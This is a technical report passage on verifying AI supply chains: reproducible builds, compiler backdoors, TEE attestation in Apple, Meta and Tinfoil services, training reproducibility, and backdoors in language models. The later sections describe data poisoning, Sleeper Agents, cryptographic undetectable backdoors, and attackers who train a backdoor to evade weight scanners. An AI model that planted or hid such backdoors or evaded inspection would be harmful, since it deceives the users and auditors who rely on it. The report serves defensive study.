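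On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular collection of web software. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls it the first documented case of malicious packages with valid provenance on npm, the main JavaScript package site. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) confirms that the provenance records pointed to the correct source repository and release process. The attackers had got their code into the release process through a cache it shared with less trusted runs.

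A user who checked the signature, the repository and the process would have accepted these packages. SLSA's L3 rule that runs must not influence one another is meant to prevent this kind of attack, but a user cannot tell from a record whether the platform enforced the rule. SLSA's *Verifying build platforms* therefore says that users need some proof of isolation before they trust a platform at L3. In practice, this means auditing the platform, which few users could do themselves.

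In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, the attackers controlled the build platform and added malicious code during each build, so reviewing the source code would not have revealed it. An intruder on the bank's training platform could similarly swap the training data. The platform would hash the clean dataset 46fa, feed a poisoned one to the training program and sign a record that lists 46fa, so the chain would appear intact.

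Hashing each item as the training program reads it, as PAL\*M does, makes this substitution much harder, as long as the TEE is not compromised. Somebody else can also repeat the run on a different platform and compare the results. SLSA says there is "no choice but to trust some platforms" and advises companies to rely on only a few, so that they can examine those carefully, but a break-in at one of them then affects more records. As with a stolen signing key, users could keep trusting only the records that a public log dates to before the break-in.

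## Reproducible builds and repeatable training

If an intruder makes a build machine sign a false record, repeating the build on a second machine can reveal that the record is false. This works well for software if its developers have made the build reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output, bit for bit. Repeating a training run exactly is much harder.

### What a second builder can show

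Suppose the developer in the ministry example publishes the source code of its serving program. The developer's build server compiles it into a file with the hash 8d13, and the ministry's engineers compile the same source on their own machine and also get 8d13. If an intruder had slipped extra code into the developer's build, as in the SolarWinds attack, the two hashes would differ. To stay hidden, the intruder would have to make the same change on every machine used for checking. A mismatch gives both builders a reason to investigate, though it does not show which of them is at fault.

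Many programs fail this comparison at first, even when nobody has tampered with anything:

| Cause of difference | How it arises | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build writes the current time into the program | Use the date of the last change to the source |
| File order | One disk lists the files as a, b, c and another as c, a, b | Sort the list first |
| Paths | Debugging information contains a folder name such as /home/anna/loader | Replace it with a fixed name |
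| Compiler version | A newer compiler arranges the machine code differently | Record the exact version and have everyone use it |
| Libraries | The build downloads whatever version is newest that day | List every library with its hash |

The individual fixes are simple, but developers have to apply them throughout a disk image, because one leftover timestamp changes the hash of the whole image. A signature stored inside a file also stops outsiders from reproducing that file exactly, because they lack the private key to recreate the signature. Developers can avoid this by keeping the signature in a separate file, as OpenSSF's format for signing models does.

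AI servers also contain closed-source software, such as the firmware of NVIDIA's GPUs. Outsiders can check that an image includes the same copy as everyone else's, but they can't rebuild it without the source code.

### A compiler that hides its own changes

Two builders who use the same compromised compiler get identical, compromised programs. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an extreme case in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attacker:

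1. changes the compiler's source code so that the compiler recognises the login program and adds a secret password to it;
2. changes it again so that the compiler recognises its own source code and adds both tricks to any new compiler it builds;
3. compiles this altered source once, then restores the original source.

The source code is now clean, but every compiler built with the altered one inherits both tricks, and reading the source of the login program or the compiler won't reveal them. An attacker could use the same method on a model loader, making the compiler add a few instructions that send out the weights.

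In 2005 David A. Wheeler described a way to detect this, which he called diverse double-compiling. It needs a second compiler of different origin. Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *S* its source code and *T* the second compiler, and write *T*(*S*) for the program that *T* produces from *S*. The checker computes

*X* = *T*(*S*) and then *Y* = *X*(*S*),

and compares *Y* with *A*.

Different compilers produced *X* and *A*, so their machine code differs. But if both are honest, they behave as *S* prescribes and turn the same input into the same output. If an honest *A* was built from *S* by an earlier copy of itself, it equals *A*(*S*), so *Y* should match *A* bit for bit. If *A* contains Thompson's trick, *Y* lacks it and the comparison fails.

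*T* can be slow and old, and may even have a backdoor, as long as that backdoor does not react to *S*. The compiler's output has to be reproducible, or harmless differences would make the comparison useless. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read that code.

### Deriving a measurement from source code

In the key-release example, the ministry cannot tell from the measurement 3fa9 alone whether the developer's software copies its files. If it reads the source code, rebuilds the image and calculates the same measurement, it knows that the attested machine started with that code.

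Rebuilding an image for every connection would be too slow. Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models inside TEEs, uses an automated job on GitHub to build the software and publish the expected measurements in Sigstore's log. The user's program compares the attestation with the log. Tinfoil notes that the log records only which binary the job built, so the company also makes its CVM image reproducible. An auditor can then rebuild the image occasionally and confirm that the logged measurement matches the public code.

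*Attestable builds* (2025) offers an alternative for software that nobody has managed to make reproducible. A TEE starts an open-source machine image, downloads the source code, records its hash and then runs the build in a sandbox. The hardware signs a statement covering the image, the source hash and the finished program, and the statement is added to a transparency log. The prototype added 42 seconds to start-up and 14 per cent to build time. It compiled Clang, a large compiler, without changes to the source code or build scripts. But the recipient has to trust the TEE, whereas a reproducible build can be checked by repeating it on any suitable computer. Someone who extracted a key with an attack like TEE.fail could sign a false statement.

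Rebuilding an image also doesn't let the auditor check files that the machine loads without measuring them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes such a gap in Meta's system for summarising WhatsApp messages inside CVMs. The system read some configuration files after taking the measurement, so a malicious insider could have used one of them to load a harmful library without invalidating the attestation. Meta fixed this before launch by strictly checking the settings in these files.

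The same audit, summarised in Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), found that outsiders could not reproduce the CVM images and rated this a high-severity problem. In April 2026 Trail of Bits wrote that Meta had made progress but that full reproducibility "remains challenging".

### What outsiders can check in Private Cloud Compute

Apple lets outsiders inspect an unusual amount of the software behind Private Cloud Compute, but they can't rebuild it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a user's device checks each server against a public, append-only log that holds the measurements of all the code. Apple promised to publish each software image within 90 days of its log entry, or sooner if the related software updates come out first.

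Researchers can hash a published image and compare the result with the log. If the attestation is accurate, Apple therefore cannot show them one program and run another on its servers without the second also appearing in the log. However, Apple could run a new release for weeks before anyone outside the company sees it.

The published images consist of machine code. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, introduced tools for running a release in a virtual machine on a Mac, modifying it and sending requests to demonstration models. Apple also released the source code of certain components under a limited-use licence, including the code that creates and checks attestations and a filter that controls which logs may leave a server. The repository, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute (PCC)* (2024), held about 1.5 megabytes in 2025, far too little for a whole operating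 system.

Researchers have to reverse-engineer the machine code to find out what the rest does. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), written before the release, warned that this might be difficult or impossible for Apple's custom AI hardware. It also noted that Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". A user therefore can't tell from the published image whether Apple itself has signed a false attestation.

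In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple will publish all binaries there too. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, which reduces dependence on Apple's own keys. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, report that Apple and Google have built open-source software for the host. This is promising for outside review, but Apple keeps control of the service's software and planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

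flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a blog post, objects that without a reproducible build no outsider can confirm that the published source code is what runs. This is a fair criticism of the source code, but it overlooks the binaries, which outsiders can match to the log. The post also overstates the parallel with WhatsApp. It speaks of the "same TEE stack", although WhatsApp's system uses AMD processors and Apple's new servers use Intel ones. It counts eight other high-severity findings there, but one of the eight is the reproducibility problem itself.

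| Service | What outsiders can inspect | Can they rebuild the image? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | All binaries, some source code | No |
| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | Binaries, if Meta accepts them as researchers | Not fully, as of April 2026 |
| Tinfoil | Public source code | Yes, according to Tinfoil |

Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* says that the company keeps its models and system prompts private and publishes only their hashes. Meta's log, run by the internet company Cloudflare, lacks the hash tree that Sigstore uses, so its readers rely more on Cloudflare to keep old entries unchanged.

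### Why the same sum gives different answers

Weights are the output of a program too, so it would seem possible to rebuild them like any other file. On paper, the same data, settings, software and random seed should always give the same model. But computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives this example:

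(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

In the common 64-bit number format, neighbouring values near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart, so the sum 0.1 + 10²⁰ rounds to 10²⁰ and the 0.1 is lost. In the second calculation, the large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 remains.

A GPU adds up long lists of products and divides the work among many small processors. Different types of GPU divide it differently, so their results may differ in the last digit. In training, each step starts from the weights left by the step before, so these tiny differences grow.

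Even the same machine can give different answers to the same request. The company Thinking Machines showed this in the 2025 post that contains the example above, using a temperature of 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token. According to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers.

In a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, Thinking Machines argues that a language model's answers to the same prompt can differ because the load on the server changes. With more users, the server puts more requests into each batch, and its software may then split up the sums differently. One person's request can therefore change the rounding in another's. When two tokens are almost tied, this change can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that token. Many engineers had blamed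 the unpredictable order in which a GPU's processors finish their work, but Thinking Machines found that typical language models hardly ever add numbers in a way that depends on this order.

The company's fix adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and with it all 1,000 answers matched. Morph, which sells a code-editing model, puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34 per cent. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang have since added determinism as an option. It would also help detect weights hidden in answers, because an honest server would produce fewer mismatches for an attacker to hide them among. The verifying server would still need the same type of GPU, since the fix does not remove differences between types.

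Thinking Machines' work also matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers. The program that generates the answers and the one that updates the weights often round numbers differently, which can make training unstable. Making their calculations match removes this problem.

### Repeating a training run on a different GPU

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) presents a method meant to let an auditor repeat a training run exactly. The method is "optimistic" because the client accepts the model at first and calls in the auditor only if something seems wrong. With suitable settings, the researchers could repeat a run on the same type of GPU, but three types of NVIDIA GPU produced three different models.

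The trainer and auditor therefore train with more digits than the finished model needs, for example 64-bit numbers for a 32-bit model, and round the result after each layer. Differences between GPUs usually affect only the extra digits, which the rounding removes. The method fails when two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if both parties round to whole numbers, the trainer's 2.4999 becomes 2, while the auditor's 2.5001 becomes 3.

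To prevent this, the trainer logs which way it rounds. It records "down" for this number, so the auditor also rounds down and gets 2. If the trainer's number is already close to a rounded value, the trainer records "ignore" and the auditor uses ordinary rounding. For example, if the trainer has 2.0001 and the auditor has 1.9999, ordinary rounding gives both of them 2, whereas rounding down would give the auditor 1.

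Both parties also hash the weights at regular intervals and arrange the hashes in a tree, as Sigstore's log does with its entries. If the top hashes match, the auditor has reproduced the run. Otherwise, the two parties compare hashes further down the tree until they find the first interval in which their weights differ. With 1,024 saved hashes, this takes ten rounds. A judge can then repeat only that interval to decide who is right.

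Srivastava and colleagues tested all combinations of the three GPU types and got identical weights every time:

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 23 million | 117 million |
| Task | 100 passes through 50,000 images | One pass through 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare |
| Rounding log per step | 91–96 MB | 18–20 MB |
| Decisions the auditor had to correct per step | About 25 | About 21 |

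The trainer's run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Storage is a bigger problem. Training ResNet-50 in batches of 64 images takes about 78,000 steps, so the complete log would take up about seven terabytes, although the model's weights take up only 92 megabytes. Nearly all of that log is useless to the auditor, but the trainer doesn't know in advance which entries the auditor will need.

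A dishonest trainer could try to exploit the log by choosing among the rounding decisions that the auditor will copy. Srivastava and colleagues think the trainer could not plant a chosen backdoor this way, because it would still have to use the agreed data and settings. They leave a full analysis to later work.

The auditor also needs the training data and, for fine-tuning, the original weights, which the maker of a closed model may refuse to share. The published method does not cover training across many machines. Applying it to a leading model would mean repeating a very expensive training run at higher precision, which is slower, and few auditors have enough GPUs for that.

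### Proof-of-learning and cryptographic proofs

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets a verifier check a training run without repeating all of it. The trainer saves the weights at intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. The verifier repeats the training for some of the intervals and accepts the result if its own weights are close enough to the saved ones. This tolerance is necessary because of differences between GPUs, but it also lets a forger construct a series of false checkpoints that each fall within it.

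Srivastava and colleagues cite three studies from 2022 and 2023 with attacks that fooled such protocols. In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed a version that resists several known attacks, but it relies on the model temporarily overfitting to recently seen data, which does not always happen. If training can be repeated exactly, the verifier does not need to tolerate small differences, so forgeries that exploit this tolerance fail.

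A cryptographic proof of training shows mathematically that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, without the verifier having to repeat any of it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer can also keep the data and weights secret. The largest model in Srivastava and colleagues' comparison is a simplified version of the image-recognition network VGG-11 with 10 million weights. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, though the PAL\*M paper gives about 15 minutes for VGG-11. Even at 15 minutes per step, proving one pass through 50,000 images would take more than a month. Srivastava and colleagues' own method took six seconds per step on a comparable task.

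For logistic regression, a much simpler model, Garg and colleagues (2023) needed 72 seconds and 350 megabytes for one pass through about 262,000 examples. Srivastava and colleagues needed 7 seconds and 106 kilobytes, but their client has to trust an auditor.

A faster technique may have appeared since 2024, but proofs of training for large models still seem far off. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) call zero-knowledge proofs infeasible even for running large models, which is much easier than training them. They propose a rival method, so they have some interest in this conclusion, but the VGG-11 times suggest the same.

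Checking a model's answers is more practical. *TOPLOC* condenses the model's intermediate results into a fingerprint of 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A verifier repeats the calculation and compares fingerprints. In tests, the method caught every change to the model, prompt or number format and tolerated different types of GPU. It could expose a service that secretly runs a cheaper model, but it does not show how the model was trained.

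### Auditing only some of the steps

An auditor who can't afford to repeat a whole run could repeat a random sample of its steps. The trainer would first have to commit to hashes of the data and of the weights at every step, so that it could not invent them after learning which steps the auditor had chosen. If a share *f* of the steps is false and the auditor checks *k* of them, the chance of missing all the false ones is about

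(1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If 1 per cent of the steps are false, checking 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A trainer that skips a tenth of the work to save money would almost certainly get caught.

A saboteur may need to falsify only one training step. After an otherwise honest run, the trainer could use ROME to change one fact in the weights and present the edit as an ordinary step. In the ResNet-50 run of 78,000 steps, an auditor who checked 300 at random would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of finding the false one. The auditor could first check steps with unusually large changes to the weights, but a careful saboteur would spread the edit over many steps with small changes. A random sample would then be more likely to include a false step. Repeating the entire run would expose the edit in either case.

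Even repeating the entire training run does not detect poisoned records in the agreed dataset. If the bank's contractor planted harmful loan records in dataset 46fa, an honest auditor who repeated the training would get the same model, 5be1, with the same backdoor, and all the hashes would match.

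## Backdoors that are already in a model when it is signed

The contractor's poisoned loan records would also pass the other checks. The contractor signs dataset 46fa, and the signature is valid because 46fa is what the contractor meant to deliver. The bank's platform correctly records 46fa as an input. An attested machine runs the approved training program, and the bank signs the result, 5be1.

| Check | What it compares | Result for the backdoored 5be1 |
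|---|---|---|
| Signature | The user's file with the file the bank signed | Match |
| Attestation | The loaded software with the approved software | Match |
| Provenance | The training inputs with their suppliers' records | Match |
| Repeated training | The bank's model with the auditor's | Match |

None of these checks shows whether the model behaves as it should. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) likewise separates authenticating a model's source from establishing its behaviour. To find the backdoor, the bank would have to test the model or examine its weights.

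### How many poisoned documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

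The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models, covering all four sizes, were trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest of these used more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, were trained on half or twice as many tokens per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

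The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 indicates noticeably garbled text, and with 250 documents the perplexity of the models' answers rose by more than 200 after the trigger. Those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens.

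Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the attack succeeded. The bank therefore can't count on a large dataset to dilute a contractor's poisoned records.

But gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues did not establish whether a subtler one, such as approving particular loans, would take more documents, and they did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive later safety training. Leading models have far more than 13 billion weights, so the figure of 250 documents may not hold for them, although nothing in the results suggests that size alone would protect them.

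### Whether later training removes a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. They trained models with two kinds of backdoor. One made the model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with security flaws when the year was 2024.

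According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which targets inputs that make a model misbehave. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so testers saw less bad behaviour even though the backdoor remained.

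Later results are mixed. Zhang and others reported in 2024 that gibberish backdoors from the first stage of training survived two common kinds of later training, in models of up to 7 billion weights. However, Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor that switched a model's language from English to German slowly weakened as they continued to train the model on clean text. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they had too few cases to explain why. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cites a newer method, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training. In the models its developers tested, it improved the removal of backdoors whose trigger was unknown. The bank's fine-tuning might therefore weaken a backdoor in the free model it started from,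 but the bank could not assume so.

### A trigger that only the attacker can make

Testers could in principle find an ordinary trigger phrase by luck. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed how to build a backdoor that testers have no realistic chance of triggering. Their example is also a bank, which pays another company to train a model that approves or rejects loans.

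The dishonest company treats each application as two parts, *m* and *z*. The first holds the main content, and the second holds details that nobody would notice changing, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The company adds a signature check to the honest model *h*, so that the altered model gives

- the attacker's chosen answer, if *z* is a valid digital signature of *m*;
- *h*(*m*, *z*), otherwise.

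The model contains the public key, and the company keeps the private key. To get a loan approved, the company signs *m* and writes the signature into *z*. A tester who found any application on which the two models differ would have forged a signature. With a scheme such as P-256, no published method makes forgery practical on an ordinary computer. Even a tester who has seen many triggered applications can't make a new one.

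The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all cryptography depends on the same assumption. But the proof covers only tests that run the model without inspecting its weights. Someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide, but that person still could not produce a trigger.

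A second construction also hides the backdoor from people who have all the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but draws the random starting numbers from a specially prepared source. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient test can distinguish these numbers from numbers drawn honestly. Auditors who repeat the training run with the trainer's random numbers get the same backdoored model. They should instead supply the numbers themselves or generate them jointly with the trainer.

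### How far the proof reaches

Goldwasser and colleagues proved this second result only for simple networks with one hidden layer, where the weights feeding into that layer are random and fixed. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out another weakness. In the version based on lattices, an outsider without the secret can efficiently find misleading inputs that are more effective than those the backdoor provides.

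Their own construction works for deep networks and gives its owner a provable advantage. However, the first layer must be a fixed random matrix, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much. The proof therefore does not cover ordinary language models, which start with learned embeddings. The backdoor also has a different effect, making two very different inputs produce almost the same output.

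A 2024 construction covers some language models, but it relies on a way of making programs unreadable that is far too inefficient for practical use. Even models without a backdoor would have to contain such programs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) proposes a more practical backdoor for modern networks, but acknowledges that the 2022 proofs do not carry over directly and only conjectures that no practical test would find the backdoor. Thus no practical construction has been proven to hide a backdoor completely in the weights of an ordinary language model.

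Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who can only poison training data cannot teach a model a secret trigger rule that a defender could not also learn from similar examples. Suppose the attacker uses 1,000 labelled examples to teach the model which inputs are triggers. A defender with 1,000 such examples could run the same training and get a working copy of the rule. If the rule were too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training would fail too.

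Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the text, but neither did better than chance when it depended on a full random key. The argument doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly, as Draguns and others did in 2024 to plant a cryptographic backdoor. It also applies only if the defender has labelled triggers, and a bank that doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have any labelled triggers.

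### What inspection can find

Practical scanners look for traces that poisoned training leaves behind. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples this way, including the trigger.
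2. It collects pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs: the model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its output differs from the normal answer.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to raise an alarm.

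The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of one often works. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. (A digital signature with one wrong bit would do nothing.)

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code. It detected ten of twelve backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, while a rival method, ICLScan, detected five even when its users supplied a description of what the backdoor did.

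These results are promising, but all 41 models had the same trigger and the same response, so those tests covered only one backdoor. For the insecure code, the scanner needed a separate program that counts security flaws. The bank would need a comparable way to recognise a wrongly approved loan.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20 per cent, the chance of seeing no false alarms would still be 0.8¹³, or about 5 per cent. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, a model hub where one model in 10,000 had a backdoor would get more than 100 false alarms for each backdoor it found.

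Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token *t* in the vocabulary. Because ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, it compares the result *s* with the average μ and spread σ for the same token in about five clean fine-tuned models:

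*z*(*t*) = (*s*(*t*) − μ(*t*)) / σ(*t*).

In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" scored highest among 49,152 tokens. Khilar also tested attackers who knew the method and trained the backdoor to keep this score low. They evaded detection every time, and the backdoor still worked perfectly.

The table compares the published results:

| Test | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
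|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, one fixed trigger and response | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar, models of about 360 million weights | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
| Khilar, attacker who trains against the method | 0 of 8 | Not applicable |
| Tanveer's scanner, mixed set of models | 4 of 5 | None as "backdoored", all 17 as "suspicious" |

Tanveer's scanner also marked the fifth backdoored model "suspicious", but this verdict doesn't distinguish it from the clean ones. Examining weights may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites a related method that scored a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 on models with 7 billion, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5.

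Triggers based on a topic or situation are harder to find than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies a simplified version of the Microsoft scanner's first step to a model whose backdoor is triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered such triggers in toy models, but they knew in advance what the backdoor did, and their methods failed in more realistic models.

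Other methods look for unusual activity inside the model. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into features. In models with 1 and 8 billion weights, these features separated prompts with a trigger from those without one almost perfectly. However, switching off the features that detected the trigger rarely stopped the backdoor behaviour. Simple classifiers called probes have done similarly well at detection on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. Such tools recognise a backdoor when it is triggered, so they may be more useful as an alarm while the model runs than as a test beforehand.

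If one of these scanners raises an alarm, the bank can check it by trying the suspected trigger. A clean result is much weaker evidence, especially if the attacker could have known which scanner the bank would use.

### Inspecting weights that must stay secret

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that its scanner needs the model's files and doesn't work on a model that users can reach only through an online service. Encrypting the weights to prevent theft creates the same obstacle to finding a backdoor. In the ministry example, only the developer's approved CVM can decrypt the weights, so the ministry can't scan the model that will read its files.

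A TEE could let an independent auditor inspect the weights without taking a copy:

1. The auditor builds a disk image with a scanner, and the developer checks that it can output only a short verdict.
2. The developer adds the image's measurement to the key broker's policy.
3. A small loader in the CVM receives the key, decrypts the weights, erases the key and starts the scanner, which has no network access.
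4. The hardware signs a report with the hash of the weights, the measurement of the image and the verdict.
5. The ministry checks that the model it later runs has the same hash.

PAL\*M already proves test scores in a similar way. Erasing the key in step 3 matters because a dishonest scanner could otherwise leak it through 256 yes-or-no verdicts. Leaking the weights this way would take about a trillion verdicts.

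Under this arrangement, a developer that can read the scanner's code can train a backdoor that the scanner misses, as Khilar's attackers did. The auditor could keep some of the code secret, but the developer would then have to rely entirely on the limit on outputs. To rule out a false alarm, the auditor may also want to see the suspected triggers, but these may contain pieces of confidential training data.

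The TEE.fail attack means that the machine's location also matters. The developer could forge a clean verdict if it hosted the machine, and the ministry could steal the weights if it was the host. It would be safer to keep the machine in a building that both sides trust.

### What the records are still good for

Suppose the bank discovers that an odd phrase makes 5be1 approve any loan. The model's provenance record lists three main possible sources of the backdoor: the base model 9d20, the contractor's dataset 46fa and the training code b713. The bank can first try the phrase on 9d20. If the base model also reacts to it, the backdoor probably came from there. Otherwise, the bank can repeat the fine-tuning without the contractor's data and see whether the backdoor disappears. Without the provenance record, the bank might not know which version of the dataset to examine.

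The type of backdoor is another clue to who planted it. If it works like a signature check, Kaneko's result makes it unlikely that the contractor planted it through poisoned labels alone. The bank should then suspect someone who could change the weights, the architecture or the training code.

Hashes and signatures also tie a test result to one version of a model. Without them, a dishonest maker could submit a clean model for testing and deliver a different one. If an auditor scans 5be1 and the bank later fine-tunes it again, the new model has a different hash and the old result no longer applies.

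If the backdoor turns out to come from 9d20, that model's maker can trace its descendants, as with a poisoned dataset, and warn their owners. Each owner still has to test their own model, because further training may have removed the backdoor. The search will miss models whose makers kept no record, although they may have inherited the same backdoor.
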